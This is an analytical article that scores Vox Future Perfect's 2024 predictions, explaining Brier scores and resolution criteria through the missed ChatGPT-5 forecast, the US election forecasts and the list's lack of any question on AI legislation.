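# Vox Future Perfect's predictions for 2024 and how they turned out

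## The list and the rules for scoring it

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox. On 1 January 2024 its staff published *24 things we think will happen in 2024*, a list of forecasts with probabilities, and promised to report at the end of the year how they had done. The list has five forecasts each on the United States, the world, science and technology, and animals, and four on culture and sports. One forecast concerns the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). It gives a 75 percent chance that OpenAI will release ChatGPT-5. Three forecasts concern that year's US elections, and none concerns AI legislation.

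### Future Perfect and its yearly list

Vox launched Future Perfect on 15 October 2018 under Dylan Matthews, a senior correspondent, and Elbert Ventura, an editor, with a $380,000 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation for its first 14 months. Its starting point was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. In Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), Matthews gave animal welfare as an example of a subject that ordinary news sections neglected. That view helps explain why a list of general predictions has as many entries on animals as on the United States.

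Six staff members wrote the 2024 list: Matthews, Bryan Walsh, Sigal Samuel, Marina Bolotnikova, Kenny Torrella and Izzie Ramirez. They are journalists, not professional forecasters. Entries in the series usually carry one writer's name or initials, so a probability is normally that writer's own judgement rather than a team average.

The 2024 list was the fifth in a row by the section's own count, since Walsh called the 2023 list the fourth in *23 things we think will happen in 2023*. The count begins with the forecasts that Matthews, Samuel and Kelsey Piper made for 2020. It leaves out an earlier set, which the section scored in Vox's *We tried to predict what would happen in 2019* (2020). The series has continued, and Walsh (2026) counted seven years in *26 things we think will happen in 2026* and promised another report card.

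Newsrooms rarely published numerical predictions and then checked them. In *Mantic Monday*, a forecasting column on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Matthews, Piper and Samuel were, as far as he knew, the first official journalists to do something like this. A prediction with a number and a deadline is harder to explain away than the confident statements pundits had long made, which were too vague to check.

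### Counting hits

Future Perfect explained that if it gave ten events a 90 percent chance each, nine should come true. A single result is therefore weak evidence of how good the forecasts were. If OpenAI had a real 75 percent chance of releasing ChatGPT-5 in 2024, there was still a one in four chance that it wouldn't, and a forecaster who said 75 percent would have made no mistake. The percentages can only be judged over a batch of forecasts, and there is more than one way to score a batch.

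The scoring methods all start from resolution, the decision after the deadline on whether a forecast event happened. The simplest is threshold scoring, which considers only whether the forecast probability was above or below 50 percent. *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (Walsh, 2025) sets out the full rule. A resolved forecast is correct if the event was given more than 50 percent and happened, or was given less than 50 percent and did not happen, and incorrect otherwise. Forecasts that nobody can resolve, for instance because a government has delayed the relevant data, are undecided and count as half a win. The 2025 list had 19 correct, four incorrect and two undecided forecasts, so it scored 20 out of 25, or .800 in baseball notation.

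Even this simple method leaves room for choices. *22 predictions we made in 2022, and the 6 we got wrong* (Walsh, 2022) gave a "batting average" of .636, or 14 out of 22, by counting 12 correct forecasts and two that were at least partly right. Giving those two half a point each, as under the 2025 rule, would have lowered the average to .591. The tally also differs slightly from the individual entries, which mark 14 forecasts as right, one as probably right and one as partially right, two more than the introduction counts.

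The bigger weakness of threshold scoring is that it ignores most of the information in a probability. Forecasts of 51 percent and 95 percent both count as right if the event happens and wrong if it doesn't. A forecaster who cares only about the hit count has no reason to decide more than whether the probability is above or below 50 percent.

### The Brier score

The usual remedy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

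Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Answering 50 percent to everything scores exactly 0.25, since the gap between forecast and outcome is always one half. That makes 0.25 a useful baseline, because reaching it takes no knowledge.

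An invented example shows how much the two methods' results can differ. Ada and Ben forecast the same four events, and the first three happen.

| Event | Happened? | Ada's probability | Ada's squared gap | Ben's probability | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| B | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| C | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| D | No | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.90 |
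| Result | | 3 of 4 correct | average 0.10 | 3 of 4 correct | average 0.35 |

Ada and Ben tie under threshold scoring. By Brier score, Ada did well, but Ben did worse than someone who gave all four events a 50 percent chance. This is because Ben was only mildly confident about the three events that happened and nearly certain about the one that didn't.

Squaring the gap also gives forecasters a reason to publish what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but publishes q. The squared gap will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so the forecaster's expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects uncertainty about the event and doesn't depend on what the forecaster publishes. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. Publishing 95 percent while believing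 75 percent adds 0.04 to the expected score, whereas under threshold scoring the same exaggeration wouldn't change the score.

The first term also limits how good a score a forecaster can expect. A forecaster who says 75 percent when the true probability is 75 percent should still expect an average score of about 0.19 on such questions.

Two real predictions from the series show the same effect. For 2022, Matthews gave a 95 percent chance that the Democrats would lose both houses of Congress, but they kept the Senate. He also gave *Belfast* a 55 percent chance of winning the Oscar for Best Picture, and it lost. Each counts as one miss, but the squared gap is 0.90 for the first and 0.30 for the second. In Walsh's 2022 scorecard, Matthews admitted to having been "wildly overconfident in my wrongness" and to feeling worse about the overconfidence than about the error.

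On the 2022 list, 15 of 21 forecasts fell on the correct side of 50 percent, counting "probably right" as right and excluding one forecast on the official cost of carbon emissions, which Vox marked partially right. The Brier score for those 21 was about 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 anyone would get by assigning 50 percent to every forecast. The Congress forecast alone accounts for almost a fifth of the total squared error.

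### Calibration, and what a score can be compared with

The remark about nine forecasts in ten describes calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such forecasts come true. Checking it means sorting the forecasts by probability and counting the successes in each group. For 2023, when the staff kept their probabilities between 10 and 95 percent, Walsh likewise explained that four of five predictions at 80 percent should come true. The 2022 list had five forecasts at 80 percent, and four came true, again counting "probably right" as right. Three of the five forecasts at 55 percent came true, the closest possible match for a group of five. One of the two forecasts at 95 percent failed.

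Groups that small can't support strong conclusions about calibration. If ten independent events each have a true probability of 90 percent, exactly nine will happen about 39 percent of the time, all ten about 35 percent, and eight or fewer about 26 percent. So even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will get a result other than nine out of ten more often than not. A list of 24 forecasts, spread over many different probabilities, rarely has even ten in one group. Judging calibration takes hundreds of forecasts, and a single year's results mostly reveal only severe miscalibration.

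Good calibration can also be uninformative. If six in ten of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 60 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't told readers which events are more likely. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.24. To score much better, a forecaster has to correctly move the probabilities towards 0 and 100 percent, so it makes sense to look at both calibration and the Brier score.

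Neither measure accounts for how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten gives the extreme example of a forecaster who can reach any score by predicting with certainty that the sun will rise each day. Scores are also not comparable when one set of questions is only somewhat easier than another. Future Perfect chooses its own new questions each year, so a better score than the year before could mean sharper judgement or just a more predictable year.

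A fairer test is to put the same questions to other forecasters. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines many people's probability forecasts, turned Future Perfect's 2020 list into a set of public questions, and for 2025 the two worked together on a tournament with a $2,500 prize pool. For the comparison to be fair, both sides also have to forecast at the same time. When Metaculus ran some of the journalist Matt Yglesias's forecasts for 2021, its users started about two months after he did and could see his numbers, which made the comparison a poor one, according to Astral Codex Ten.

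### Writing the test

This arithmetic depends on someone deciding whether each predicted event happened. A forecast therefore needs a resolution criterion, a stated test for deciding this. In this series, the people who write the criteria also apply them a year later, so a loose criterion gives them a good deal of discretion in scoring their own predictions.

Some entries define their terms carefully. For 2022, Matthews defined "inflation" as the Federal Reserve's preferred index without food and energy, averaged over the first three quarters because the last quarter's figures would arrive too late. For 2025, Matthews wrote that a law would count as repealing the Affordable Care Act, the Obama-era health insurance law, only if it did at least three of five listed things. Congress then passed a bill with large health care cuts. On Matthews's reading in Walsh's 2025 scorecard, the bill did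 two of the five, so it didn't count as repeal.

Samuel gave a 70 percent chance that the Biden administration would set its official figure for the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide at $100 or more. By the end of 2022 the group responsible had announced nothing, but the Environmental Protection Agency, which belongs to that group, had proposed $190. Samuel called the forecast "partially right", which the Brier formula can't use because it accepts only a 1 or a 0 as the outcome.

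Small changes in wording can change the event being predicted. Metaculus' *Future Perfect 2020 Series* describes its question on a US invasion of Iran as a stronger statement than Vox's, and its question on China's Uyghur internment camps as a weaker one. If the wording of a new question proved ambiguous, the organisers agreed to defer to Vox's later decision. Joining two events has a similar effect. Matthews thought afterwards that 95 percent had been about right for the Democrats losing the House, but the prediction also included the Senate. Losing both was much less likely, and the probability was not lowered to match.

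The clearest example, which leads into the 2024 list, is the section's prediction that Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX was developing, had a 70 percent chance of reaching orbit in 2023. The reasoning was sensible enough, since the launch had been delayed repeatedly but SpaceX's other rockets had succeeded in 99 percent of nearly 200 launches. SpaceX flew Starship twice that year. The first flight, in April, broke up within minutes. On the second, in November, the upper stage reached space before it was lost. But SpaceX had planned for both flights to fall just short of a full orbit and for the upper stage to come down in the Pacific near Hawaii, so a flight could have gone entirely to plan without clearly fulfilling the prediction.

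The 70 percent forecast was a miss under the criterion as written, with a squared gap of 0.49. If the criterion had been "reaches space", the November flight would have met it and the same forecast would have had a squared gap of 0.09. A careful forecaster would have given that easier event a higher probability, which would have made the gap even smaller. In his 2024 forecast for the rocket, Matthews called the orbit test ill-chosen and wrote a new one. That is a fair way to fix a bad criterion because the old forecast keeps its result and the new test is public before anyone knows the answer.

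## The forecast that OpenAI would release ChatGPT-5

Bryan Walsh gave a 75 percent chance that OpenAI would release ChatGPT-5 by the end of November 2024, and only a product with that name would count. OpenAI released nothing called ChatGPT-5 or GPT-5 that year, so the forecast was a miss. Before the deadline, OpenAI did release a model that was far better than GPT-4 at hard mathematics, but under a different name. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, a little over eight months after the deadline.

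### Why Walsh said 75 percent

Walsh expected a release mostly for business reasons. OpenAI faced competition and needed revenue, and a better model would help with both. OpenAI's lead did look thin at the time. *14 predictions about 2024* (2023), from the technology newsletter Platformer, said that OpenAI's and Google's models were already roughly level by most accounts. Walsh also cited Metaculus, where the median forecast for GPT-5 was September 2024.

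Walsh noted, however, that OpenAI might become more cautious after the crisis of November 2023, when its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned a few days later after a near-mutiny by the staff. Even so, Walsh remarked that a probability of 75 percent might be too low.

The Metaculus median of September 2024 supports the forecast less than it seems to, because it means only an even chance that the event comes by then. To reach 75 percent by the end of November, half of the remaining probability would have to fall within two or three months, and OpenAI had announced no date. The Metaculus question, *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), also concerned an announcement, which can come months before a release.

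OpenAI's previous releases suggested a later date. GPT-3 came out in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, almost 34 months apart, and each gap in the series had been about twice as long as the one before. Another 34 months would have put GPT-5 at the very end of 2025, but Walsh's deadline was less than 21 months after GPT-4's release. Three gaps are a weak basis for a trend, and OpenAI had far stronger rivals in 2024 than in 2020, so a shorter wait was a sensible guess. GPT-5 came out just under 29 months after GPT-4.

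### A product and a model

The name "ChatGPT-5" combined the names of a product and a model. ChatGPT is the chatbot that people use in a browser or an app. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are trained models that generate answers, and one product can run on several models. For example, OpenAI put the GPT-4o model into ChatGPT and also sold developers access to it for their own software (*Hello GPT‑4o*, 2024). GPT-5 later became the default model in ChatGPT, which kept its name.

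Walsh obviously meant GPT-5, so any sensible judge would have counted its release on time as a success, even though the strictest reading required a model named "ChatGPT-5". The slip was a common one, and OpenAI's own GPT-4o page has a section headed "ChatGPT-4o Risk Scorecard". The more serious problem was that the criterion depended entirely on a name. It set no requirement for what the new model could do, and OpenAI could call its next big advance whatever it liked.

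### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-4o first, on 13 May 2024. It was twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4, cost developers half as much, and handled speech and images better. But OpenAI described it as matching GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, so it was a small advance for people waiting for a smarter model.

The bigger change came on 12 September, when OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI (2024) considered the advance in reasoning large enough to justify "resetting the counter back to 1", so it named the series o1. The company said it would also keep releasing GPT models, so GPT-5 remained possible, but its best model for hard problems was now not part of the GPT series. According to a company post in TechRadar's *12 Days of OpenAI* (2024), the full o1 replaced the preview in ChatGPT on 5 December, which was five days after Walsh's deadline.

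A reasoning model such as o1 writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to good results. The model learned to break hard steps into easier ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when the first one failed. Earlier GPT models improved mainly because OpenAI used more computation to train them. With o1, accuracy also rose with the computation used for each answer. OpenAI's graph shows this on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation.

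OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high school math students in the United States. With one attempt at each problem, o1 averaged 74 percent. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised that to 83 percent, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent. GPT-4o, which lacked the new training, gained less from repeated attempts, rising from 9 percent with one attempt to 13 percent with 64.

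On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. Altman called it the start of the "next phase" of AI (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*). Outside safety researchers would get access before the public, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3 mini* reported that the smaller o3-mini was expected at the end of January 2025. Users would be able to choose how much computation the model used on a problem. François Chollet, who helped create ARC-AGI, a test of how well AI adapts to unfamiliar tasks, reported that o3 scored 75.7 percent at a low setting that cost about $20 per task. The high setting would cost thousands of dollars per task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI teases next generation o3 reasoning model* (2024). o1's scores had been modest when ARC Prize tested it a few months earlier.

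OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview on 27 February 2025, o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that combines a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. GPT-5 replaced both GPT-4.5 and o3 in ChatGPT. OpenAI had returned to the GPT name, which now also covered its reasoning models.

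### Why GPT-5 came late

Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, identified the model code-named Orion as GPT-4.5 and judged that its capabilities already lagged behind those of competitors' models on the day it came out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presents the model as the next step in scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data. People in early 2024 had imagined GPT-5 as roughly this kind of model. The lower number suggests that OpenAI didn't think the improvement was large enough to call the model GPT-5, although its announcement doesn't give this reason.

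Cost was also a problem. Altman described GPT-4.5 as "giant" and "expensive", and told users that the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run these models. Subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan had to wait as a result, Quartz reported. Developers paid $75 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $150 for every million it produced, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. OpenAI wasn't sure it would keep selling access.

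OpenAI's plans for GPT-5 also grew. By February 2025 the company intended to merge the GPT and o series, probably starting with GPT-5 (Waters, 2025, *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview*). In April Altman said that GPT-5 would be delayed further, and OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini in the meantime, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. Merging the two series meant more work, and OpenAI could sell the separate reasoning models while it did that work.

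It is less clear when OpenAI began training GPT-5. In 2024 Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, showed a Business Insider headline that OpenAI had started training its "next frontier model". The headline doesn't name the model, which could have become GPT-4.5 or another model.

Walsh had worried that caution after the board crisis would be an obstacle, but it explains little of why GPT-5 didn't come out in 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o six months after the crisis and o1-preview four months after that. Walsh was right that competition and the need for revenue would keep new models coming. Those pressures gave OpenAI a reason to release better models, but no particular reason to call one of them GPT-5.

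### Slower progress, or progress under other names

The failed forecast could mean that AI progress had slowed, or that it had continued in models with other names. OpenAI's published scores on GPQA, a set of very difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, help show which. GPT-4o can stand in for GPT-4 here, since OpenAI said it matched GPT-4 Turbo on text and reasoning.

| Model | Release | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
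|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 51% | 9% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 73% | 45% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 77% | 74% |
| o3-mini, high setting | early 2025 | 80% | 87% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 88% (pro version) | 95% (2025 exam) |

The settings varied between announcements, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT-4.5 improved a good deal on GPT-4o but did no better than o1-preview on either test, even though it was OpenAI's largest model and came out five months later. Progress looked slow and expensive among the models with GPT in their names, but when OpenAI's other models are included, AIME scores rose from 9 to 74 percent within a year.

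By August 2025, users had therefore already received much of the improvement over GPT-4, but GPT-5 still improved on o3. It scored 46.2 percent on HealthBench Hard, a difficult set of medical questions, compared with 31.6 percent for o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT 5 offers its best coding performance yet*. OpenAI also found that GPT-5 outperformed o3 while producing 50 to 80 percent less text.

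These are mostly OpenAI's own numbers, and outside testing supports them only in part. The jump in mathematics is well supported. The research group Epoch AI measured o1-preview at 82 percent and GPT-4o at 51 percent on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and at 31 and 6 percent on mock AIME problems. The jump in science looks less certain, at least for the preview. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* lists scores of 50 percent for o1-preview and 49 percent for GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the version of the science test that OpenAI used for o1, while OpenAI had reported 73 and 51.

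The improvement also varied across everyday uses. OpenAI expected GPT-4o to remain more capable than o1-preview for many common tasks in the near term. In blind comparisons, its human trainers strongly preferred o1-preview's answers for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. Someone who used ChatGPT to draft emails could reasonably have felt that little had changed in 2024.

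The second reading fits the evidence better. Returns from building ever larger GPT models did look disappointing, but OpenAI had found another way to make progress on problems that need long reasoning. It has since moved on to the GPT-6 series, and as of December 2026 its GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable public models.

### The penalty, and how others worded the question

Walsh's 75 percent forecast was wrong, so its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.75 squared, or 0.5625. That is more than twice the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would have scored. If Walsh had acted on the suspicion that 75 percent was too low and said 90 percent, the score would have been 0.81.

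Other forecasters were also too optimistic, though some were less confident. In late 2023 a Manifold market put the chance of GPT-5 coming out before 2025 at about 62 percent, which would have earned a penalty of 0.38. Its deadline was a month later than Walsh's, so the gap in confidence was slightly larger than the difference between the two percentages. Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?* quotes the market's rule for a change of name, which applied if OpenAI abandoned the GPT numbering and would clearly never release a GPT-5. The release of o1 did not meet that condition because OpenAI promised to continue the GPT series.

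Polymarket, a real-money betting market, used a looser test. Struct's *Will OpenAI release GPT 5 in 2024* reproduces the rules, which accepted either a product named GPT-5 or a recognised successor to GPT-4 that was a step comparable to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but not GPT-4.5. The last trades priced "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar, so traders did not think o1 qualified, even though the rules allowed another name. This is some evidence against the most generous view of Walsh's forecast, that it was wrong only about the name.

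In December 2023, Platformer made the more modest prediction that GPT-5 would begin training in 2024, and that an announcement by the second half of the year would confirm that work on the next frontier model had begun. The Business Insider headline is consistent with the predicted announcement but does not establish whether the model was GPT-5. In *The world of AI in 2024*, Nover wrote that OpenAI was expected to release GPT-5 but gave no probability.

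Describing the model's abilities doesn't always solve the naming problem. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* includes a forecast from 8 January 2024 that OpenAI would release "GPT-5 or GPT-4.5", and that it would be noticeably more capable than GPT-4. The forecaster later thought that GPT-4o and o1 were about as capable as a GPT-4.5 should be, but graded the prediction "Unclear" because the models' names broke the earlier pattern.

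A better criterion would have used a benchmark score instead of a model name. Suppose Walsh had given a 75 percent chance that OpenAI would release, by the end of November 2024, a model that scored at least 70 percent on GPQA Diamond. By OpenAI's figures, o1-preview met that threshold in September, so the penalty would have been 0.0625 instead of 0.5625. By Epoch AI's figures, o1-preview fell 20 points short, so the criterion would also have had to specify whose measurement counted.

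## The election forecasts and the missing question on AI law

Dylan Matthews made three forecasts about the November 2024 US elections. He gave Donald Trump a 55 percent chance of returning to the White House, Republicans an 85 percent chance of taking the Senate, and Democrats a 55 percent chance of taking the House of Representatives. Only the first two came true. The electoral votes below come from the National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results*, and the seat counts come from the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives.

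| Forecast | Probability | Official result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump returns to the White House | 55% | Trump 312 electoral votes, Kamala Harris 226 | 0.20 |
| Republicans take the Senate | 85% | 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats, 2 independents | 0.02 |
| Democrats take the House | 55% | 220 Republicans, 215 Democrats | 0.30 |

The three squared gaps average 0.18, below the 0.25 baseline. All of that advantage comes from the Senate forecast. The two forecasts at 55 percent average just over 0.25, so Matthews did no better on them than if he had put both at 50 percent.

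### The model behind the Trump forecast

Matthews based the Trump forecast on a statistical model by Jay DeSart, a political scientist at Utah Valley University. A candidate needs 270 of 538 electoral votes to become US president, and almost every state gives all its votes to the candidate who wins the state, so the model predicts the result state by state. Using polls from October 2023, it predicted 297 electoral votes for Trump and 241 for Joe Biden. Trump's average lead in those polls was only 0.2 points.

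DeSart (2024), in *Long-Range State-Level 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*, sets out the equation. It predicts the Democratic share of the two-party vote in each state, ignoring minor candidates:

Democratic share = 1.017 × previous share + 0.524 × poll share + 2.544 × home state − 0.988 × terms − 27.423

The previous share is the Democrat's share of the vote in that state four years earlier. The poll share is the Democrat's share in national polls 13 months before the election. The home-state term adds about 2.5 points for a candidate in their home state, and it made no difference in the closest states of 2024. The last variable is the number of terms in a row that a party has held the White House, counted as positive for Democrats and negative for Republicans. Democrats had held it for one term, which lowered their predicted share by about a point in every state.

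A Trump lead of 0.2 points means a Democratic poll share of about 49.9 percent. With that share, the equation forecasts a Democratic loss in any state where Biden won less than about 51.4 percent of the two-party vote in 2020. Six states that Biden had carried were near or below that threshold.

| State | Electoral votes | Democratic share, 2020 | Equation's forecast for 2024 | Result, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
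| Georgia | 16 | 50.1% | 48.7% | 48.9% |
| Arizona | 11 | 50.2% | 48.7% | 47.2% |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 50.3% | 48.9% | 49.6% |
| Pennsylvania | 19 | 50.6% | 49.2% | 49.1% |
| Nevada | 6 | 51.2% | 49.8% | 48.4% |
| Michigan | 15 | 51.4% | 50.02% | 49.3% |

The first five states have 62 electoral votes. Adding the 235 from the places Trump won in 2020 gives 297, the total Matthews reported. In the election, Trump won all six states, so the model's only mistake in the Electoral College was Michigan, where it predicted a Democratic win by a few hundredths of a point.

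The equation missed these six states by about three quarters of a point on average, which is very good for a forecast made a year ahead. Some of that accuracy was luck. The equation's average error across all states from 1996 to 2020 was 2.3 points, even though DeSart had fitted it to those elections.

### How much credit the forecast deserves

Matthews's forecast assumed that Trump would face Biden, but Biden withdrew on 21 July 2024 and Harris became the Democratic candidate. The forecast still counts as correct because it predicted Trump's return, not his defeat of a particular opponent. That result alone doesn't show whether the reasoning behind the forecast was sound.

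Most of the model did not depend on Biden personally. Past results and terms in office are counted by party, so only the polls and the home-state bonus change with the candidate. DeSart had already been working on this problem. For the 2024 forecast he averaged 85 poll match-ups from October 2023, 65 of them between Biden and Trump and the rest involving other candidates, including Harris, Nikki Haley and Ron DeSantis. This version predicted 312 electoral votes for the Republican and 226 for the Democrat, which was the exact result.

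Voters' reasons for opposing Biden also carried over to Harris. In *The 2024 Presidential and Congressional Elections*, Jacobson attributes Trump's victory largely to unhappiness with prices and illegal immigration under Biden. In a large survey of voters, approval of Harris as vice president and approval of Biden as president had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. About half of the voters disapproved of both, and 91 percent of that group voted for Trump.

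This was much less obvious before the election. In a paper published online on 15 October 2024, three weeks before the vote, DeSart noted that newer polls looked considerably better for the Democrats than the model's forecast. Among the models in that year's collection that predicted the Electoral College, five forecast a Trump win and three a Harris win, according to *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections*. Matthews had favored the eventual winner ten months before the election, before the Democratic candidate was settled.

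Matthews gave the Republican only a 55 percent chance of winning, barely better than even. DeSart's simulations put the chance at about 74 percent. If Matthews had published that number, the squared gap between his forecast and the result would have been 0.07 instead of 0.20.

The lower number was still more sensible. DeSart's simulations put the Democratic share of the national vote between 49.4 and 51.9 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That range is about as narrow as it would be if errors in different states were unrelated and mostly cancelled out, but in real elections a party that does worse than expected in Pennsylvania usually does worse in Wisconsin too. The equation's national error had been larger than 1.25 points, half the width of the range, in two of the seven elections used to build it. In 2024 the Democratic share was 49.2 percent, just below the range. DeSart forecast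 that the Democrat would win the national vote and lose the presidency, but Trump won both, which happened in only 13 percent of the simulations.

The forecast was also sensitive to the polls. If the Democrat's poll share had been 51.9 percent instead of 49.9, the equation would have predicted Democratic wins in Nevada and Pennsylvania and left Trump with 272 electoral votes, two more than he needed. He would have needed Wisconsin to reach 270, and the equation would have predicted that he won it by less than a tenth of a point.

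The election was also close, so the result doesn't suggest that Matthews should have been nearly certain. Trump won the national vote by 1.5 points, which the Council on Foreign Relations ranks as the fifth smallest winning margin since 1900. By the official counts, Harris would have won with 270 electoral votes if about 115,000 people in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had voted for her instead of Trump.

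### The Senate and the House

The Senate forecast was the easiest of the three. Republicans held 49 seats before the election, according to the U.S. Senate, and needed 51, or 50 if they also won the vice presidency, since the vice president breaks ties. Joe Manchin, elected as a Democrat in heavily Republican West Virginia, was not running again, and his seat alone would bring them to 50. Republicans won it and beat three sitting Democrats. Three of their four gains came in states that Trump won easily. The fourth was in Pennsylvania, where Dave McCormick won by about 15,000 votes out of almost seven million.

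The House forecast failed by three seats. Jacobson calculates that Democrats would have won a 218–217 majority if North Carolina Republicans had not redrawn the state's congressional districts, which gave their party three more seats. The legislature adopted that map in October 2023, so it was public when Matthews made the forecast. A forecaster who thought the House was almost evenly balanced had a good reason to raise the Republicans' chances by a few points.

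### Whether the three forecasts fit together

The forecasts gave a Trump win, a Republican Senate and a Democratic House each a better than 50 percent chance. Matthews wrote that House and presidential votes increasingly move together, which makes all three outcomes together unlikely.

A 55 percent chance of a Democratic House leaves 45 percent for a Republican one, so the chance of Trump winning together with a Republican House was at most 45 percent. If the two results were independent, it would have been about 25 percent, which is Trump's 55 percent chance of winning multiplied by 45 percent. Matthews's remark implies that the true figure should be well above 25 percent.

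Recent elections give a rough idea of how far above. In the six presidential elections from 2000 to 2020, the winner's party also won the House five times. The exception was 2012, when Barack Obama won and Republicans kept the House. If the chance of the same party winning both is five in six, Matthews's two probabilities imply these combinations:

| Outcome | If unrelated | If aligned five times in six |
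|---|---|---|
| Trump and a Republican House | 25% | 42% |
| Trump and a Democratic House | 30% | 13% |
| Democratic president and a Democratic House | 25% | 42% |
| Democratic president and a Republican House | 20% | 3% |

The forecasts do not contradict each other. Someone who expects one party to win everything, but is unsure which, can consistently give 55 percent to Trump and 55 percent to a Democratic House. But the chance of both happening was only about 13 percent, which readers would have had to work out themselves. A fourth forecast, on whether Republicans would win the presidency and both chambers, would have made Matthews's view much clearer.

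The 85 percent forecast for a Republican Senate fits too. If a Trump victory made a Republican Senate almost certain, because of West Virginia and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, those cases account for about 55 of the 85 percentage points. The other 30 had to come from the 45 percent of cases where he lost, which implies a two in three chance of a Republican Senate under a Democratic president. That was reasonable, since Democrats were also defending seats in Montana and Ohio.

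Whenever one party wins both the House and the presidency, exactly one of Matthews's two forecasts comes true. That happens five times in six, so he was very likely to get one hit and one miss. The pair is therefore a poor measure of his skill under threshold scoring. Under the Brier score, the two squared gaps add up to 0.505 whichever party wins both.

Later evidence supports Matthews's remark about the votes. Jacobson found a correlation of 0.987 between the House and presidential votes across districts in 2024, equal to the record set in 2020. Only 16 of the 435 districts chose a House member from one party and a presidential candidate from the other, down from 87 in 2000. Thirteen of the 16 voted for Trump and elected a Democrat to the House, which partly explains why the House was so close in a year when Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

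### No forecast on AI law

None of the 24 forecasts was about AI legislation, although AI law was already in the news when the list came out. Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and in December European Union negotiators had reached a political agreement on the AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law of any major government.

Four subjects would have made good questions for 2024.

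The EU's AI Act was the most predictable. A political agreement was already in place, so a forecaster could have given final approval a probability of 90 percent or more. The European Parliament approved the Act in March, the member states gave final approval in May, and it entered into force on 1 August. It bans a few uses of AI, regulates high-risk uses such as hiring, and sets extra duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

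Colorado's AI act was much harder to foresee because legislators introduced the bill only in April. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. The act requires developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about such things as jobs, loans and housing.

California came closest to regulating frontier models when its legislature passed SB 1047 in late August. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harms such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings. State senator Scott Wiener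 had introduced the bill in February, so forecasters could not have named it on 1 January.

Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in 2024. A bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap of policy recommendations in May, but it was not a bill. Predicting that no such law would pass would have been safe in an election year with a divided Congress, though the prediction would have needed a definition of "comprehensive."

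### One question with different answers

A forecast on AI law would have depended heavily on its resolution criterion. Suppose Future Perfect had asked whether, by 31 December 2024, a US state would adopt a law requiring frontier model developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. "Adopt" could mean that legislators pass the law, that a governor signs it, or that it comes into force, and the three laws of 2024 reached different stages.

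| Law | Passed in 2024 | Signed in 2024 | In force by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, but its first duties applied from February 2025 |
| Colorado's AI act | Yes | Yes | No, its duties were due to start in 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | Yes | No, vetoed | No |

Only SB 1047 fits the question as worded, because Colorado's act concerns discrimination and the EU's law is not a US state law. The answer is yes if the test is "passed" and no if it is "signed" or "in force". A 60 percent forecast would have had a squared error of 0.16 under the first test and 0.36 under the other two.

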